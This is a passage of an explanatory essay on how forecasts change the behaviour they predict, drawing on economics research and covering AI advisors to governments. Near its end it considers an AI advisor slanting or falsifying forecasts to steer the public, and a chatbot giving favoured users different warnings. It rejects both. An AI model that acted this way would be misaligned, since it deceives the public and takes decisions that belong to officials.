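The greatest danger is that people read only one row. A minister who looks only at the first year will see 100,000 installations from the one-year grant and 87,500 from the permanent one, and may choose the one-year grant even though it leads to fewer installations overall. A newspaper may report that the government expects 105,000 installations, without mentioning that this depends on households believing the grant will end. Readers may then expect long waiting lists and order sooner, so the forecast would change the outcome in a way the advisor had tried to prevent.

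An advisor can reduce this risk by putting the comparison first and including the condition in every sentence that contains a number. "105,000 if households expect the grant to end" is harder to misquote than a figure in a table whose condition is in another column. A single number with a range is enough for a forecast that few people will act on, or one that covers only the next few days.

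## How can governments keep policy sound when forecasts may fail?

In an interview with the Richmond Fed, the economist Eric Leeper describes two bad reactions to Lucas's critique. Some economists decided they could no longer analyze policy at all. Others thought that models built from individual decisions had solved the problem and they could go back to fine-tuning the economy. Leeper thinks it is more useful to ask which parts of a model economists can still trust when a government does something unexpected. Governments can also limit the damage from a wrong forecast by how they choose and run their policies.

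### Small changes

A government can do something slightly unusual without people concluding that it has adopted a new rule. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, use this fact to work out when a model fitted to past data is still safe to use. They divide the effects of a policy change into direct effects, which occur while people still believe the old rule holds, and expectations-formation effects, which occur when people change their minds about the rule. Lucas was worried about the expectations-formation effects. If they are small, the old model will be nearly right.

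Leeper and Zha propose a warning statistic, which divides the direct effect of a planned change by the typical size of such effects in the past. A value near 2 or above means that people would rarely see such an effect under the old rule. Suppose each monthly surprise from a central bank moves prices permanently by the same amount. Random surprises partly cancel out, so after K months their typical total has grown only with √K. If the bank instead makes a surprise two-thirds of the usual size in the same direction every month, the statistic is

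(2/3)K / √K = (2/3)√K.

It reaches 2 after nine months and about 4.6 after four years.

In their simulation, a central bank follows one of two rules, with money growth averaging about 3% or 13% a year. People see how fast money grows and infer which rule is in force. The table shows the results for output after four years, in multiples of the typical direct effect.

| Surprises, as a multiple of the usual size | Warning statistic | Effect of changed beliefs |
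|---|---|---|
| 2/3 every month for four years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 every month for four years | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 every month for four months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The huge surprises quickly convinced people that the rule had changed, but people went back to believing in the old rule when the surprises stopped. The steady small surprises in the top row reduced people's confidence in the old rule from 98% to 4%. A government that takes many small steps in the same direction may therefore be less cautious than it looks.

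Policy changes that pass the test can still have large effects. In September 1990, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate was 8.2%. Raising it to about 9% for a few months would have kept the statistic below 1.5 for output, prices and unemployment. Yet in Leeper and Zha's model, the chance of a recession in 1991 would have been 53%, compared with 27% on the path the Fed followed. Holding the rate at 8.2% for four years would have been a larger departure from the Fed's usual behavior, with a statistic of about −7 for output, because the Fed would normally have cut rates as the economy weakened.

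The statistic can give false alarms. When Leeper and Zha made the two rules more alike to match US data, the steady surprises in the top row still produced a warning even though they hardly changed people's beliefs. The statistic can also miss a real danger if people already doubt the old rule. And it requires a record of normal variation, which doesn't exist for a new kind of tax.

### Acting on uncertain estimates

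Another reason for caution, which the economist William Brainard set out in 1967, is that governments don't know exactly how strong a policy's effects are. Suppose inflation is 2 points too high, and each point on the interest rate is equally likely to lower inflation by 1 point or not at all. A central bank that treats the average effect, half a point, as certain will raise the rate by 4 points. Inflation will then end up either 2 points too low or still 2 points too high, so the squared error is 4 either way, the same as if the bank had done nothing. If it raises the rate by only 2 points, the squared error is either 0 or 4, and averages 2.

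In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) consider a central bank at the start of 2006, choosing interest rates for the next two years with the data available at the time. If the bank treated its estimates as exact, it would raise the rate from 4% to 15.2% by the second quarter, cut it for three quarters, and raise it again to 16.2% in the seventh. If it instead minimized the average loss over all the plausible estimates, its path would be smoother and its expected loss would be 55 instead of 66. In simulations, this method did better for at least 95% of the plausible versions of the economy.

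They also tested a simpler correction, which they call "principled gradualism", that moves the estimated best policy partway back toward the current one. It usually helped, but much less than averaging did. In theory, it helps mainly when the best policy is close to the current one, so it is not a safeguard when the current policy is badly wrong.

Even the smoother path would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row. Kitagawa and Martinalli doubt that people would keep being surprised and suggest using Leeper and Zha's statistic to check.

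### Building a new rule from old surprises

A new policy rule is supposed to change people's expectations, so a government can't evaluate it by assuming those expectations will stay the same. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to evaluate a rule using evidence from several kinds of past policy surprise. They assume that policy affects people's behavior only through the path of interest rates they expect, whether that path comes from a rule or a one-off announcement. Economists can then imitate a new rule by combining surprises that together produce the same expected path.

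Suppose an oil shock raises inflation, and the government wants to know what would happen if the central bank raised rates by one point for every point of inflation. The figures below are invented and are in percentage points above normal.

| | Interest rate, this year | Interest rate, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
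| Surprise rise this year | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rise announced now for next year | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the total, the interest rate matches inflation in both years, so this is the forecast for the new rule. An older method uses only surprises that take effect at once. It would use a larger surprise to make the rule hold this year, then add another next year. Because people in that calculation don't expect the second rise, the method predicts inflation of 2.33 this year instead of 2.

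Economists would need a separate surprise for every future period to imitate any possible rule. McKay and Wolf had only two, one with brief effects on interest rates and one with lasting effects, but could approximate most of the rules they tried. They could not approximate a rule that holds the interest rate constant. The method also assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change, so it is better for evaluating a different response to recessions than a new inflation target. It fails if people treat a rate change as news about what the central bank knows.

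In *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, Fujiwara and Pagan (2024) object that researchers can't learn the effects of announcements about future policy from the data, because there are more kinds of shock than observed variables. McKay and Wolf use outside measures of particular surprises, so their results depend on the quality of those measures.

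### Promises the government will want to break

Both methods assume that the government will carry out the policy in the forecast. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain that it often won't, because the policy is time-inconsistent. This means that it is the best policy to announce but no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose 100 households are thinking of building there. Each would gain £20,000 from living by the river but lose £50,000 to floods if there were no levees, and levees cost £3 million. If everyone believes the government will never build levees, nobody builds there, and nobody loses anything. But once 100 houses are there, the government must choose between £5 million of flood damage and £3 million for levees, so it builds the levees. Households that foresee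 this will build. They gain £2 million in total, and taxpayers pay £3 million.

An AI advisor might forecast that no houses will appear if the government refuses to build levees. That forecast depends on the government keeping its word, which this one won't do. Before relying on an announced policy, an advisor should therefore ask what officials will want to do after people have responded to it.

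The same problem can cause inflation. Suppose a government will always accept slightly more inflation in return for lower unemployment until inflation reaches 4%. People who know this expect 4%, so the country ends up with 4% inflation and unemployment still at its natural rate. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, unemployment would be no higher. Better forecasts don't help, because the problem arises even when officials understand the economy perfectly and care about the future.

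Governments can give up the choice in advance by binding themselves to a rule. If a law bans building on the flood plain, officials never have to decide whether to protect 100 families living there. Patent law similarly stops a government from letting everyone copy an invention as soon as it exists, which would discourage the next inventor. But a later parliament can repeal a law, and a binding rule may prevent a sensible response to an emergency. In Kydland and Prescott's model of investment tax credits, even the best rule depended on conditions at the start, so the government would later want to replace it.

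### Policies that work in several models

When experts disagree about how people will respond, a government can look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever expert is right. The table gives invented losses for two policies, and lower losses are better.

| Model | Tuned policy | Moderate policy |
|---|---|---|
| People look far ahead | 10 | 13 |
| People look ahead a little | 14 | 13 |
| People expect the recent past to continue | 60 | 18 |
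| Average | 28 | 14.7 |
| Worst case | 60 | 18 |

The tuned policy is the better choice for a minister who is certain that people look far ahead. But if the other two models are equally likely, the tuned policy has a lower expected loss only if the minister gives the first model at least an 88% chance.

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, compared interest-rate rules in three models of the US economy. If people look ahead, a central bank does best to change rates very gradually, because people adjust their spending as soon as they expect further changes. If people only extrapolate from the past, the same rule makes the economy unstable. A moderately gradual rule worked well in all three models when the central bank cared about output as well as inflation, but no simple rule did when it cared only about inflation.

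Simple policy rules tend to work across more economic models than complicated ones. Levin, Wieland and Williams, in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, report that rules with many parameters can fit one model closely but typically perform poorly in others. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003), a rule that responds to the inflation forecast one year ahead did very well in five models, whereas rules that rely on longer forecasts were less robust. An AI advisor could easily design a rule with hundreds of parameters, but such a rule may perform poorly if the model behind it is wrong.

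Choosing the policy with the best worst case can go wrong if one model predicts a disaster under every policy. Suppose a fourth model predicts a world recession, with a loss of 100 under the tuned policy and 101 under the moderate one. The tuned policy now has the better worst case, but only because it loses one point less in a recession that neither policy can prevent. Kitagawa and Martinalli therefore discuss comparing regret, which is the loss from a policy minus the loss from the best policy in the same model. The greatest regret is 42 for the tuned policy and 3 for the moderate one.

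None of this protects a government from a possibility missing from every model. If none of the Czech National Bank's models had accounted for companies borrowing in euros, comparing the models would not have revealed that problem.

### Trials

A trial lets a government observe how people respond instead of relying on models, but a small trial can miss responses that appear only when the policy covers everyone. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobseekers and 300 vacancies, and coaching makes an applicant twice as likely as an uncoached one to be hired. If a trial coaches 10 of them, about 59% of those 10 find work, compared with 30% of the others, so the program looks successful. But if the government coaches all 1,000, there are still only 300 jobs, so 30% find work, the same as with no coaching.

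Other responses also depend on scale:

- **Prices:** Installers won't raise their prices because 50 households receive a heat pump grant, but they may if 50,000 do.
- **Avoidance:** Accountants have little reason to design a scheme to avoid a tax that only 20 firms pay.
- **Duration:** People who know that a trial will end may treat its benefits as temporary, like the firms in Lucas's tax credit example.
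- **Politics:** If a trial allowed one house on the flood plain, the government would not build levees for it. It would build them for more than 60, because the damage would then exceed the cost.

A better trial varies the share of people who take part from town to town. If 90% of jobseekers in another town receive coaching, about 32% of those coached find work, compared with 16% of the rest. That is about 30% overall, the same as in towns with no coaching, so the program has mostly moved jobs from some people to others. This design costs more because the government has to compare enough whole towns to rule out chance. It still can't measure responses that spread across the country, such as a change in national wages or interest rates, and some policies, such as a new currency, can't be tried in one town.

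### Monitoring

Before a policy starts, officials should write down which relationships the forecast relies on and how far each can shift, as in the sample heat pump statement. They should then check those relationships directly, because Hendry and Santos's simulations showed that forecasts can look normal after an equation has become badly wrong.

Retraining an AI advisor can hide a failed forecast. Suppose the advisor predicts that a new tax will raise £100 million a year, but firms find ways to avoid it and it raises £80 million, then £78 million, then £77 million. Developers retrain the model every year, and the retrained model predicts that next year's revenue will equal this year's. Its error falls from £20 million to £2 million and then to £1 million. The model appears to improve, although the tax now raises £23 million a year less than the minister expected when choosing it. Officials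 can see this shortfall only if they keep the original forecast and compare it with actual revenue.

Kydland and Prescott studied economists who re-estimate their model after every policy change and then choose the best policy for the new estimates. In some plausible economies, the process never settled down and made the economy less stable, but in most it settled on an inferior policy. In the inflation example, for instance, once people expect 4% inflation, each year's data can confirm that 4% is the best the government can do without showing that a binding promise would have been better.

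An advisor also needs to know why the government acted. Central banks usually raise interest rates when demand is strong, so high rates in past data are partly a sign of strong demand. If a bank raises rates only to follow a plan it made in advance, the increase is not a sign of strong demand. Kitagawa and Martinalli show that updating a model as if it were would lead to wrong estimates. Governments should therefore record which decisions followed their usual practice and which departed from it.

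Officials can keep a comparison group by starting a program in some randomly chosen districts a year before the others. The comparison ends when the remaining districts join, and firms there may start preparing before then.

Fixed review dates make it harder to ignore bad news, but they can also change behavior. If a tax credit is due for review in two years, firms may treat it as temporary and hurry to use it. The government can reduce this risk by saying in advance which findings would lead it to change the policy. People then have a rule to plan around, although anyone who wants the policy to end has a reason to manipulate the figures.

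### Several AI systems, the same mistakes

A minister might hope to catch one AI advisor's mistakes by asking two others. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested how much independent information this provides, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old models by now. Each forecast 568 yes-or-no events on the platform Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. If k equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

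k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is about 1.2. Spiro's own estimate is about 1.3.

Part of this correlation probably comes from chance in how the events turned out. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so even two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 30% chance would have identical errors. All three models also gave too high a chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared mistakes. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but removing the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlation.

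Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved toward what the models later predicted. But they also moved toward the actual outcomes, and after adjusting for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. This is weak evidence that people don't adopt AI errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and experienced forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy an AI system. The models in the study also didn't exist in early 2023, so forecasters could not have been copying them.

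Before ChatGPT's release, people's errors across five topics already resembled those of AI models, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. Five topics are too few to be sure the pattern holds more widely, but if it does, human experts may share some of an AI advisor's blind spots. A minister would do better to combine sources that work in different ways, such as an economic model, a survey of the firms affected and people who have run similar programs. The people preparing each forecast should finish it before seeing the others.

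### When the public has AI too

Firms and citizens can also use AI to predict what the government will do. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people can partly predict how officials will respond to events. A builder who knows nothing about flood policy can now ask a chatbot whether the government usually protects houses on flood plains. So promises that a government won't want to keep are likely to fail sooner.

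People may also notice changes in policy rules faster. Past data mostly reflect how people responded when they had to work out a new policy for themselves, so a change too modest to alter beliefs in 1990 might alter them today. Faster adjustment could also help. The wheat growers who needed more than ten years to adjust to the government's food reserve might have done so before the next planting if they had had an AI system that understood it.

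Shared mistakes are a greater danger. Suppose 1,000 households are each planning to buy a heat pump, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly expecting a grant and waiting for it. If they judge independently, about 100 will wait, and the number will almost never exceed 130. If they all follow one AI system with the same 10% chance of error, usually none will wait, but one time in ten all 1,000 will. Installers can cope with 100 delayed orders, but 1,000 could put them out of business.

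A ministry can partly prepare for this by asking the most popular AI systems the public's likely questions before it announces a policy. If most of them predict that the grant will end early, many households will probably get the same forecast, and the ministry can plan for a rush.

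## May an advisor choose a forecast for its effect?

Suppose a finance ministry is about to publish its AI advisor's forecast for a troubled bank. If the advisor forecasts that the bank will fail, depositors will rush to withdraw their money and it will fail. If the advisor forecasts that the bank will survive, they will keep their money there and it will survive. Both forecasts are fixed points, so the advisor will be right whichever one it gives, and accuracy provides no reason to prefer either.

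Forecasting survival can also do harm, even though it seems the obvious choice. Suppose depositors would lose £100 million if the bank failed now. If it survives, it will attract new savers, and there is a 10% chance that it will fail next year with losses of £600 million. Announcing survival cuts the expected loss to £60 million, but some of that loss would fall on people who opened accounts because the forecast reassured them. Whether that is acceptable is a question of values that better forecasting can't settle. Staying silent can also influence depositors, since those who have heard rumors may take it as confirmation.

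### Accurate and harmful

Accuracy can also be a sign that a forecast is doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to treat fewer end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Fast-growing tumors are deadlier but also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

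The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 patients with each kind of tumor. The last row gives the chance that the model ranked a random survivor higher than a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 50 | 20 |
| All survivors | 120 | 90 |
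| Chance of ranking a survivor higher | 60% | 75% |

Thirty more patients die, and the model appears to have improved.

A helpful model can appear to get worse. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks when nobody takes a preventive drug. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk patients and give them the drug, and heart attacks in that group fall from 40 to 15. The model's ranking score falls from 70% to 56%, because it predicted heart attacks that the drug then prevented. A regulator who judged the two models by this score would keep the radiotherapy model and drop this one, even though its use prevented 25 heart attacks.

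The radiotherapy model would fail a calibration test, since it gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 50% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new data, it would predict 20% and pass. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding whom to treat.

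Such mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Mertens (2024) points out in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* that doctors who withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis never get a signal that they might have been wrong.

The hospital in the radiotherapy example confused a low chance of survival with a low benefit from treatment. A government would make the same error if it reserved job training for people already likely to find work. To avoid this error, officials need to estimate how much the training changes each group's prospects, ideally with a randomized trial.

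### Taking the effects out

Fybish and Susnjak contrast two approaches that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi identified. "Mitigation" means modeling people's reactions to a forecast and adjusting the forecast to allow for them. "Appraisal" means letting a forecast's effects count in its favor. Khosrowi found neither satisfactory, because mitigation may give up useful effects and appraisal may let modelers' values damage their credibility.

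Mitigation still involves forecasters in politics. In the earlier hospital example, a forecast that 80% of beds would fill made people so careful that only 40% did, whereas a forecast of 53% came true. A forecaster who insists on accuracy publishes 53%, which leaves the hospital fuller than the 80% forecast would. In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) agrees with Khosrowi that preferring accuracy in such a case is also a choice between outcomes. At the troubled bank, mitigation can't determine which forecast to publish, because both already allow for depositors' reactions.

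Khosrowi proposed instead that modelers should make the same choices whatever social outcome they want. This is a good check on bias, since an epidemiologist's choice of infection rate should not depend on whether they support lockdowns. Ortmann objects that the rule requires forecasters to ignore effects they can foresee, and that ignoring them is itself a value judgment. The ministry could follow the rule by tossing a coin to decide whether to forecast the bank's failure or its survival, which nobody would want.

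### Counting the effects

The debate about whether a forecast's effects should count in judging it grew out of the Covid-19 pandemic. On March 16, 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published projections in which demand for critical care far exceeded the number of beds. The British government changed its strategy immediately. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that people should judge such a model by its effect on the epidemic as well as its accuracy. Similarly, a doctor who warns a smoker of a likely heart attack has not failed if the smoker quits and stays healthy.

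Van Basshuysen and colleagues apply this only to judging models afterwards. They reject building or choosing a model for its effects, writing that "there should be no wishful modelling". Ortmann finds this distinction hard to maintain, since the doctor surely gives the warning in the hope that the patient will change. But the warning is also true, and the patient is free to ignore it.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects to praising "doomsday predictions" for frightening people into behaving well. Governments use models to work out whether a restriction is worth its cost, and modelers who exaggerate because they already favor the restriction have assumed the answer. Suppose a lockdown would cost £3 billion and save 1,000 lives, and the government is willing to spend up to £2 million to save a life. The benefit is worth only £2 billion, so the government should not order the lockdown. If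 the modelers report 2,000 lives instead, the benefit appears to be £4 billion and the government goes ahead. The modelers have then made the trade-off for the government, which spends £3 million per life when it was willing to spend at most £2 million.

This is a strong argument against false forecasts, but it doesn't settle what to do when the evidence fits several models equally well. Ortmann's example is the "tragedy of the commons", a model in which every country gains by continuing to emit greenhouse gases whatever the others do. If governments believe it, they may stop trying to cooperate, and its prediction will come true. Other models allow for cooperation that builds up over time, or for benefits such as cheaper energy that make cutting emissions worthwhile even for a country acting alone. Ortmann argues that if belief in the pessimistic model is already making it come true, researchers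 will influence what governments do whether they keep using the model, replace it or say nothing.

Ortmann concludes that steering people without their consent is sometimes justified. The argument shows that forecasters can't always avoid responsibility for an outcome. But it depends on the pessimistic model having discouraged cooperation, an effect Ortmann takes from earlier work and doesn't measure. Having to choose doesn't make every choice acceptable, and nothing in the example requires researchers to publish a model they think is false.

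### Leaving the choice to officials

An advisor could instead tell officials that either forecast for the bank would come true if announced, and let them choose, since they, unlike an AI system, answer to voters or to parliament. Pérez-Ortiz similarly argues that AI should support policymakers' judgment and not replace it.

Ortmann identifies four ways in which using forecasts to steer people may be wrong: the forecaster may conceal what it is doing, make a decision that belongs to someone else, give a distorted picture of the world, or bring about an outcome that some people reject. Openness and a proper mandate can remove most of these objections. When a government asks economists to design an auction, for instance, the economists use models to shape how firms bid, and everyone involved knows it. But a minister's approval wouldn't entitle an advisor to publish a forecast it didn't believe,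 because a mandate doesn't make a false statement true.

The ministry may be unable to tell the public all its reasons for predicting that the bank will survive. If it announced that a forecast of failure would also have come true, it might start the run it wanted to prevent. Even a conditional forecast can make a run more likely. Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly says that the bank will face a run if 10% of customers withdraw their money. Customers who hear this become so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are now enough to start one. The ministry may therefore need to keep its reasons confidential at first. It could still record which forecasts the advisor offered and why officials chose one, then publish the record once the danger has passed. Without that publication, a government facing an election could protect itself by announcing that the bank will survive, and next year's savers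 would never learn its motive.

Officials sometimes have no time to compare forecasts. In March 2020, Britain's scientific advisers moved from listing options to recommending a single one, closing schools. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that such advice is appropriate in a fast-moving crisis. Advisers who openly recommend a policy also have less need to slant their forecasts, because ministers can see what the advisers want and ask for the evidence separately.

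### Three hard cases

In the hospital example, an advisor aiming for mitigation would forecast 53%. One who counts the forecast's effects would choose 80%, because that warning saves lives by prompting the precautions that keep it from coming true. The advisor can usually avoid the conflict by forecasting that 80% of beds will fill if nobody takes precautions.

The harder case is when a true warning doesn't move people enough. Van Basshuysen concedes in *Performative Power in Science* that an exaggerated warning may then have better results, because people can be slow to respond. But officials have better tools than exaggeration. They can order restrictions or pay people to stay at home, and citizens can see and contest those decisions.

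**A reassuring forecast that the advisor doesn't believe.** Suppose another bank has a 90% chance of failing if the ministry says nothing and a 60% chance if the ministry announces that the bank is safe. Mitigation and the ban on wishful modelling both rule out the announcement, though someone who cared only about effects might approve it. The bank will probably fail anyway, and depositors who would have withdrawn in time will then lose their savings because they trusted the ministry.

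Officials can make a promise, which is better than a false prediction. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Ortmann notes that the speech made Draghi famous for supposedly saving the currency. Draghi could make this promise because the bank had the authority and the money to act on it. A finance ministry could likewise guarantee deposits, which would remove most people's reason to run on the bank. An AI advisor can only recommend that the ministry give such a guarantee.

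**A choice between true forecasts.** This is the easiest case to defend, because the advisor doesn't have to lie. Mitigation can't settle which forecast to give, so the choice has to take their effects into account, and officials are the right people to weigh those. The wording still matters, because "The bank will survive" suggests that its survival is certain and doesn't depend on the announcement. "The bank can pay its depositors, and we expect most of them to stay" is more accurate and would probably calm people nearly as well.

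### When people find out

Forecasters can lose trust even if they are honest. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that many people thought the Imperial College projections had been too pessimistic, and that this may have made the British government more reluctant to order a short lockdown when its scientific advisers called for one in autumn 2020. They don't establish that it did, and the government also faced other pressures.

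Deliberate steering would do more lasting damage. Suppose an advisor doubles its estimates of deaths to make people more careful, and they find out. They will start to halve every figure it publishes, so an honest forecast of 10,000 deaths will be read as 5,000. The advisor then has to keep doubling its estimates just to be understood, and the doubling no longer makes anyone more careful. Friedman argued similarly that inflation lowers unemployment only while people don't expect it. People may also stop believing the advisor's forecasts on other subjects, including those it never altered.

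### The same answer to millions of people

Van Basshuysen worries most about forecasts that are influential but not very good. One example is a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which associated public debt above 90% of GDP with negative growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts. In 2013, Thomas Herndon and two co-authors reported a spreadsheet error and other serious flaws in the paper.

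Van Basshuysen writes about scientists, but a popular AI system could have much more influence. Suppose a bank can repay 15% of its depositors at once. An economist's warning reaches 5% of them and half act on it, so 2.5% withdraw their money and the bank survives. If 40% of depositors get the same warning from one chatbot and half act on it, 20% withdraw and the bank fails.

The chatbot could cause the bank to fail while giving each customer sensible advice. Suppose a customer has £10,000 in the bank, the bank has a 1% chance of failing, and moving the money costs £20. The expected loss from leaving it there is £100, so the customer should move it. If the chatbot gives every customer that advice, the bank will fail. A human financial adviser with 50 clients can ignore their own influence on the bank, but a chatbot with millions of users can't. The chatbot may also be advising the finance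 ministry, which wants depositors to keep their money in the bank.

Widespread use makes mistakes harder to find as well. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers training a medical model could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That works only if there are enough patients whose treatment didn't depend on a prediction, and there would be few if nearly every hospital used the same model.

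Van Basshuysen proposes that scientists should be responsible for the quality of their forecasts and for harm they can foresee, while universities, journals, the press and political institutions share responsibility for how much influence those forecasts gain. This division fits AI companies less well, because a developer controls how its system answers and also strongly influences how many people use it. Outsiders can't check millions of private conversations the way Herndon could check a published paper. Developers could make checking easier by publishing their systems' answers to common questions about banks, taxes and epidemics. They should also ensure that their systems give everyone who asks the same forecast. Otherwise a system could reassure most depositors while warning a favored few to withdraw their money.
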